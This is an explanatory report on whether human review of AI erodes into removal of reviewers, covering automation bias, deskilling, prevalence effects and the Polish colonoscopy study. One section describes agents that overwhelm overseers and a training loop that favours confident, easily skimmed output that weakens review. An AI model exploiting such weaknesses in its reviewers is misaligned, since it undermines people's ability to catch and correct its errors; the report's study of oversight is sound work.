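# Oversight erosion and the case for removing human reviewers of AI

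## What is the claimed loop, and what would make it a ratchet?

Human oversight of AI means people monitor what an AI system does, check its output and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that use AI in medicine, accounting and software rely on this oversight, and some laws require it. A reviewer is someone whose job is to check an AI system's output or actions and who can correct or stop them.

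Human review of AI only works if reviewers can tell good output from bad. Since the 1980s, automation researchers have warned that working alongside a machine can weaken that ability. A stronger claim has grown out of this warning: the weakening then becomes a reason to remove the reviewers, and an organisation that has removed them cannot easily bring them back. This would make the process a ratchet, meaning that each step makes the next one easier and going back harder.

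### The five links

An imaginary hospital department can illustrate the claimed loop. Ten radiologists there read chest scans. The hospital buys an AI system that marks suspicious areas and drafts a report on each scan. The radiologists become its reviewers, who look at each scan and draft, then sign the draft or correct it.

1. **AI takes over routine work.** The radiologists stop reading most scans from scratch.
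2. **Reviewers defer to the AI or lose skill.** After some hundreds of correct drafts they check less closely. Over the years they also get worse at reading a scan alone, and trainees who have only ever seen drafted reports never become good at it.
3. **The measured value of review falls.** An audit shows that the radiologists change few drafts and miss many of the wrong ones.
4. **The fall becomes a reason to cut review.** A manager cites the audit and proposes that some reports go out unsigned.
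5. **The means of return disappear.** Radiologists leave and training posts close. Nobody reads scans independently any more, so the hospital no longer knows how often the AI is wrong.

The radiologists who remain read fewer scans, get less practice, and so become weaker reviewers still.

This chain requires somebody to notice the decline in skill before a manager can cite it, but the decline tends to stay hidden while the AI is working. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 cancer-care professionals for a year after their hospital system adopted an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and staff reported more confidence. Some months in, clinicians began to say things like "My intuition is rusting" and "I approve too quickly". These are self-reports, and nothing on the hospital's dashboards matched them.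 Managers do see the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, so a reviewer who approves everything looks redundant, whatever the reason for approving.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the early part of the loop in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), while writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the operator from the system. They then leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

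Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner, at a moment when the plant is already malfunctioning and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators learn how the plant behaves only by acting and seeing what happens, and this knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The imaginary hospital has the same problem, because its first reviewers learned to read scans unaided and their successors will not have.

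Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The organisation also asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, though it installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

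None of this amounts to the full loop. In Bainbridge's account, the wish to remove the operator comes first and the loss of skill follows. The ratchet claim needs the loss of skill to cause the removal. Bainbridge also did not think that people should always stay. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, and says the plant should not exist if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

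### The restatement for AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extended the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running code. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user must pursue a goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission until the user approves without looking. Developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work that would maintain their judgement.

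The paper also describes a feedback loop that runs through training. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer approves a fluent explanation quickly. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weaken the next review. This loop is separate from the one that runs through managers' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people will end up further outside the loop, but they document no organisation that dismissed its reviewers because they had become bad at reviewing. They want organisations to support reviewers with planted errors, enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

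It is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven, ranging from decades of human-factors research to developers' complaints and preliminary brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but only measuring the same reviewers repeatedly would settle whether people adapt.

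### Three ways for a reviewer to fail

Suppose a radiologist signs a report that misses a tumour. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that very different problems can cause such an error.

The radiologist may not have followed the case. Even a fully skilled radiologist who first sees it at the last minute, without the earlier scans or the patient's history, can easily make a mistake. Psychologists say that such a person lacks situation awareness, a grasp of what is currently happening. The remedy is time and information. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

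Alternatively, the radiologist may have deferred to the machine, accepting a draft that missed a tumour they would have found alone. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion that is wrong or to miss what the system fails to flag. Gan and Gan cite earlier research in which training and instructions failed to prevent it, even among experts. Changing the order of work is a more promising remedy, for example by having the radiologist record a reading before seeing the draft.

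The remaining possibility is that the person lacks the skill. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice, and the remedy is practice. (Some writers also use the word for a management strategy of giving work to less skilled, cheaper staff.) Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. A radiologist who never acquired the skill needs the original training, and a refresher course does little.

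Two tests help distinguish reviewers who lack a skill from those who have it but don't use it. Measuring a reviewer's performance with the AI switched off shows whether they have the skill. Leaving the AI on and planting a wrong draft shows whether they use it. A radiologist who passes the first test but fails the second does not need more practice. Gan and Gan use the term "verification capacity" for the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check.

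Deferring to AI can lead to deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the accumulated result of automation bias. On its account, each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they erode the skill. Yet deskilling doesn't seem to require automation bias, since a radiologist who relies on an AI that is always right shows no bias and still loses practice.

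### Two rival explanations for shrinking review

An organisation may cut review for reasons that have nothing to do with weaker reviewers. The AI may have become good enough to need less checking, or review may simply cost too much. A little arithmetic keeps these apart. Let N be the number of drafts, e the share that contain an error, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, h the harm each catch prevents, and C the cost of review, including delay. Leaving aside correct drafts that reviewers spoil, the net value of review is

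V = N × e × d × h − C.

In the claimed loop, d falls. If the AI has improved, e falls. On the cost explanation, C is too high or has risen.

Suppose the hospital's AI drafts 10,000 reports, 400 of them wrong, and the radiologists catch 300 of the errors. Some years later they catch only 150. If the AI still makes 400 errors, the radiologists have got worse and 250 errors now reach patients. If the AI makes only 200, the radiologists are catching the same share of errors as before and 50 get through. The override rate is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to tell which has happened. In the first case, restoring the radiologists' earlier skill could catch another 150 errors, but in the second they haven't lost any skill.

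AI can clearly overtake the people who check it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts get roughly 65% right. The best AI baseline got 39% in late 2023, and the leading model gets about 94% in 2026. These figures make the "good enough" explanation plausible, but they don't establish it for any particular job, because answering exam questions is a different task from catching another system's mistakes.

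Cost has more direct support in the literature, though mostly as prediction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on automated software security, argues that when a system repairs a flaw in seconds, a human approval step is a bottleneck that organisations will remove. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) expects the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Cost can also act through d. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that productivity targets may reward quick acceptance over scrutiny, so reviewers catch less even though their skill is intact. Managers may also foresee the loss of skill and accept it. In Gan and Gan's model, they foresee it perfectly and still let skill decline when a reliable tool makes it less useful.

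### What would count as evidence

Each link in the loop needs its own evidence. The Polish colonoscopy study found that doctors working without AI detected fewer growths after AI was introduced than before. This bears on the loss of skill but not on the later links.

| Link | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over routine work | Work records show reviewers handling far fewer cases unaided | Reviewers still do a good share of cases themselves |
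| Reviewers defer or lose skill | They accept planted errors they would catch alone, or unaided performance drops compared with similar people who do not use AI | Both measures hold steady or improve |
| Measured value of review falls | Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors of the same difficulty | Corrections fall only because the AI errs less |
| The fall becomes a reason to cut review | Minutes, budgets or policies give poor review as the ground | They give cost, speed or AI accuracy, or poor review leads to retraining |
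| The means of return disappear | Organisations try to restore review and cannot find or train people | They restore it at moderate cost and within a tolerable time |

Gan and Gan survey the evidence from medicine and aviation and conclude that none of it isolates whether a change in practice alters later independent detection, or how long effective retraining takes. The second gap is more serious for the claim of a ratchet.

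### Why reversibility decides the matter

The loop could operate without being a ratchet. If the hospital could rehire radiologists within months and they soon read as well as before, cutting review would be a reversible mistake. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) distinguishes slow adjustment from hysteresis, in which a system stays in its new state after the cause has gone. With slow adjustment, skill recovers once people stop using the AI, whereas with hysteresis it stays low until a further intervention, such as paid retraining, raises it.

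*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows how that could come about. In its model, people work either alone or with AI and tend to copy peers who do better. Practice raises their skill and reliance on AI lowers it. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has switched, though, a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and others will follow only if that person holds out long enough to become good again. With the model's standard settings, the population goes back only when the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, either state can persist. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold to 0.49, but changing the speed at which skill erodes has no effect on it. People in the model copy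 one another and have no manager who could order a return, so the thresholds do not transfer to a hospital, but the finding that faster relearning makes it easier to go back probably does.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) derives irreversible dependence from three assumptions: learning requires some existing ability, it requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. The irreversibility seems to depend largely on the first assumption. An individual with no skill can learn from a teacher, so the assumption suits an organisation, or a whole profession, with no teachers left.

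In one real case, however, eroded skills began to recover. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a company whose accountants had relied since 2008 on software that calculated the depreciation of clients' assets and filled in the tax reports. In 2015 managers wanted a uniform IT system and replaced the software with a product that lacked this function. Months later clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had carried out one step of the calculation, because the old software had done it automatically and some of the accountants had not known the step existed. The company called in the software vendor's consultants, made training compulsory and had staff work backwards from old spreadsheets. By mid-2017 skills were clearly rising.

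So the company reversed the loss in about two years, and managers who discovered it responded with training and did not dismiss anyone for it. The evidence is thin. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same company, reports that only three interviewees had used both systems, and the researchers relied on interviews without testing anyone's skill. The company had also kept resources that, under the ratchet claim, would be gone. Its accountants were still employed and still responsible for the reports, the old records were available, and outside experts could be reached by phone. *AI Debris* (2026) cites this same company when it warns that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced. Withdrawal alone did not restore the ability here, but the ability did return once the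 company worked to rebuild it.

Recovery would be much harder if new experts were no longer being trained. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that when a task takes a long time to master, losing the junior jobs may also remove the way people become experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same threat to apprenticeship. A hospital that cut review but kept a few radiologists reading a random sample of scans without AI would still have experts in practice who could teach, and an ongoing estimate of the AI's error rate. A hospital that closed its training posts would have to recruit radiologists from elsewhere, which would work only if other hospitals were still training them.

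## How often do human reviewers miss an AI's mistakes?

Reviewers can let an AI's mistakes through by deferring to it, long before they lose any skill. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s. In a typical experiment, they give people an automated aid, make it fail on chosen cases, and count how many failures people catch.

The rates vary widely. In one experiment, military cadets followed wrong advice only about 4% of the time. In another, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the wrong rating. Raw rates can mislead because people also make mistakes without AI. A radiologist who misses a faint tumour that the AI left unmarked might have missed it alone. Measuring automation bias requires comparing performance with and without the aid on the same kind of case, which several well-known experiments don't do.

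### Flight simulators

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

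Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

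Yet the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. Where the aid worked, they responded correctly to 11 more events than the unaided students. On the 12 events where it failed, they got fewer than six right, while the unaided students got nearly all of them right. So an aid can improve the combined performance of person and machine while making the person much worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which is a reviewer's job.

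The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, and the true figure was 94%, so blind trust does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

A further experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not help, nor did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped somewhat. These students made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but just as many omission errors.

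Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on such errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here. The claim about training seems slightly too strong, since Skitka found that one kind of training cut one kind of error by a third. Still, the students followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, so they were not a dependable safeguard.

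Airline pilots made these errors too. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Some pilots "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared, so reviewers' accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

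### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

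Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the two figures overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help from right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, cites separate evidence of harm from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

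Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures to practice. The AI was simulated, the readings affected no patients, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. Real consequences probably make radiologists more careful. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists who see many errors have more chance to grow suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In practice, a radiologist might therefore follow a given wrong suggestion more readily than in the experiment but see far fewer of them. If a very experienced radiologist's accuracy falls by 37 percentage points on wrongly advised cases, it falls by 11 points over all cases when 30% of suggestions are wrong,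 and by less than one point when 2% are.

In a more recent experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product's marks on the images. The results appear in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the radiology site AuntMinnie. On 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. On another 14 cases, in which the AI had marked healthy tissue as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI.

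Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixated on slightly fewer spots when the AI had missed a cancer, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the large drop in detection. Readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. But the round with AI always came second, and readers flagged fewer cases in that round both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a general reluctance to flag anything the second time.

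People also defer to other people. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If a hospital replaced its AI with a human colleague's draft report, its radiologists might miss the colleague's mistakes too.

### Wrong advice from language models

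Large language models (LLMs) give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. Sánchez considers it plausible, though untested, that this makes people defer to the advice more.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference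 was 14 percentage points.

If these scores average all six cases, including the three with sound advice, the drop on the three with flawed advice was about twice the overall drop. The doctors given flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, so even if they got every case with sound advice right, they must have been right on about half of the flawed ones. The trial shows that the course did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no group of untrained doctors.

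In a Madrid simulation, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, which allowed a comparison that most such experiments lack. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. In those cases, the doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% of the time when they could not.

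Doctors and AI evidently go wrong in the same way on hard cases. Counting each match as deference would have overstated deference more than threefold. The remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either a large effect or none. Overall, the doctors did better with the AI. After adjustment, their top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with it, compared with 62% without it. They did slightly worse with it on the easiest quarter of cases. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

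Programmers have trouble judging an LLM's work too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an LLM-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Half of the assertions in the test were wrong. For example, one function returned the elements that two lists have in common. The wrong assertion for it looked reasonable but would reject a correct result if a shared element appeared twice in the first list.

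The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so their confidence would not have helped a manager decide which judgements to trust. The experiment did not include assertions written by people, so the weak checking it found may have nothing to do with deference to AI.

### Do explanations help?

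If reviewers miss errors because they cannot see how the AI reached its answer, explanations ought to help. The evidence for this is mixed.

Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan gave several hundred hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (December 2023). With advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, they got 61.7% right. When the AI also explained its predictions, they got 63.9% right, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

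Kaufman and Murali added plain-English comments to some of the assertions they showed programmers. The comments did not help overall. Programmers who saw an inaccurate comment judged less accurately than those who saw an accurate one, and were more confident than those who saw no comment.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, the largest gain of any group.

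Their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. Radiologists who saw wrong reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time, so seeing the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%, which could account for part of the gain. Radiologists who saw the ranked list did much worse, choosing its top answer 63% to 80% of the time when that answer was wrong. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so some of these differences may come from the cases themselves.

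The effort needed to correct an error may matter as much as the quality of the AI's explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

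Experimenters usually make an aid fail often, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe enough failures. In practice, a good AI may fail once in a hundred cases. Rare failures are harder to catch because people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) demonstrated the effect in people who label data. As the researchers made targets rarer, the annotators missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, when 10% of items were targets, the annotators missed more than half of the targets.

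False alarms and misses moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the annotators were demanding more evidence before they reported a target. If they had merely become careless, there would be no particular reason for false alarms to fall. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why a sensible person might do this. Suppose that a share p of an AI's drafts contain an error and that a radiologist forms an impression x of each draft. To make as few mistakes as possible in total, the radiologist should reject a draft when

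P(x | wrong) / P(x | right) > (1 − p) / p.

The left side measures how much more likely this impression is if the draft is wrong than if it is right. When half of all drafts are wrong, the right side equals 1, and any evidence of an error is enough to reject. When one draft in a hundred is wrong, the right side is 99, and the evidence has to be very strong. With errors this rare, a radiologist with the same eyesight and knowledge will let a larger share of them through, because a draft that looks slightly odd is usually fine.

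A hospital may not want its radiologists to decide this way, because missing a tumour is much worse than taking a needless second look. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the right side becomes (1 − p) / (kp). With k = 99 and one draft in a hundred wrong, the right side equals 1 again, so radiologists should act on any evidence of an error. Few reviewers calculate this, but the results of the labelling experiment are consistent with reviewers starting to demand more evidence.

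False alarms also become more of a burden as errors become rarer. The programmers who caught 49% of wrong assertions also rejected 26% of correct ones. If they reviewed 1,000 assertions at these rates and 50 were wrong, they would catch about 25 errors and reject 247 correct assertions, so about nine out of ten rejections would be mistaken. Programmers who noticed this would have good reason to reject fewer assertions, but they would then miss more errors.

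Adding reviewers does not always help. A majority vote does better than individual reviewers when each is right more often than not, but worse when each misses more than half of the errors. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 57%. In the labelling experiment, the miss rate in the worst condition rose as the researchers pooled more judgements. Letting any one of the three reviewers stop a draft would cut the miss rate to 17% but cause many more false alarms.

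The prevalence effect makes the hospital's audit harder to interpret. As an AI improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain without having lost any skill. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence of deskilling. A test with many planted errors may also overstate the share of errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. The labelling experiment does not show how strong the effect is among professionals such as radiologists, who have trained for years to find rare abnormalities.

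### Trained staff at their own work

Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias because their participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, who try to finish tasks quickly and had no stake in, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the other studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Participants' lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in both mammography experiments were also experts doing familiar work, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

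Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. Participants first identified a military target themselves, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The cadets' training may explain their better result, but the researchers say they cannot prove this because the two groups also differed in other ways. The rates may also be low because participants had to answer before seeing any advice, which some researchers propose as a remedy.

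Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Doctors may also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, and they may instead have used it poorly. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so a fair test of reviewers has to include correct output as well as errors.

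The MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, offers indirect evidence about how much harm deference does in routine care. It randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or under the usual system, in which two people read each image. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 under the usual system. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI had not marked them, more should have surfaced later in the AI group, unless something offset the loss. The AI did find cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, and these gains may have hidden a decline in the radiologists' own vigilance, as the aid's successes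 did in the flight simulator. The trial's headline results do not show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught.

### Deference without loss of skill

The flight-simulator and mammography experiments give good reason to think that people, including experts, overlook some machine errors that they would have caught alone. This can happen without any loss of skill. The students in the simulator had only just learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. The Nottingham readers detected 71% of the cancers in question when they worked alone and 39% six weeks later with the AI switched on. That drop does not mean that they had forgotten how to find the rest, and nobody tested them alone again afterwards.

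Whether years of such deference wear the skill away is a separate matter, which only tests with the AI switched off can settle.

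## Do experienced doctors perform worse without AI after working with it?

Most researchers who have tested doctors without AI after they worked with it have studied colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

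Computer-aided detection software marks suspected polyps on the live video. A doctor who uses it still has to spot the polyps it fails to mark, which takes the same skill as searching without the software.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists there had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. In about three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers excluded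 the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

This result became the standard example of AI deskilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) said it "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

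The study's design cannot support such firm conclusions. The four centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, which switched the AI on or off depending on the date. This randomisation only allows a fair comparison between AI days and non-AI days after the AI arrived, which tests whether AI helps. The deskilling result compares the later non-AI days with an earlier period when nobody had AI. All 19 doctors went on to use the AI, and the study had no group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without it, so anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have caused the drop. Because of the trial, The ASCO Post reported that colonoscopies were "randomly done" with or without AI, and a reader could easily take the deskilling result for a randomised finding.

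*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's appraisal of the study, points out that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomised all of the later non-AI patients.

### What else changed that winter

The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the freed capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

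Some of the recorded differences make this explanation less likely. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women, though it was also slightly younger. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what the doctors had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

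Workload may not explain the decline in performance. The doctors did many more diagnostic procedures, but the screening procedures had stopped, so they may not have been any busier overall.

The results with AI also suggest that something besides lost skill affected detection rates. In the later period, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or 25.3%, compared with the 28.4% they had achieved without AI in the autumn. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the mix of Polish patients had not changed and AI had helped as much as in those trials, the rate with AI should have been about 35%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. It is also possible that the AI did little at these centres, or that the doctors had become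 so passive that they did worse even with its help. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could itself be due to chance.

The drop also varied a great deal between centres:

| Centre | Without AI, before | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rate fell furthest at the two centres where it started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever else happens. Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out the centre with the largest drop is not a fair test, but it shows how much the result depends on one centre. However, the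 rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved.

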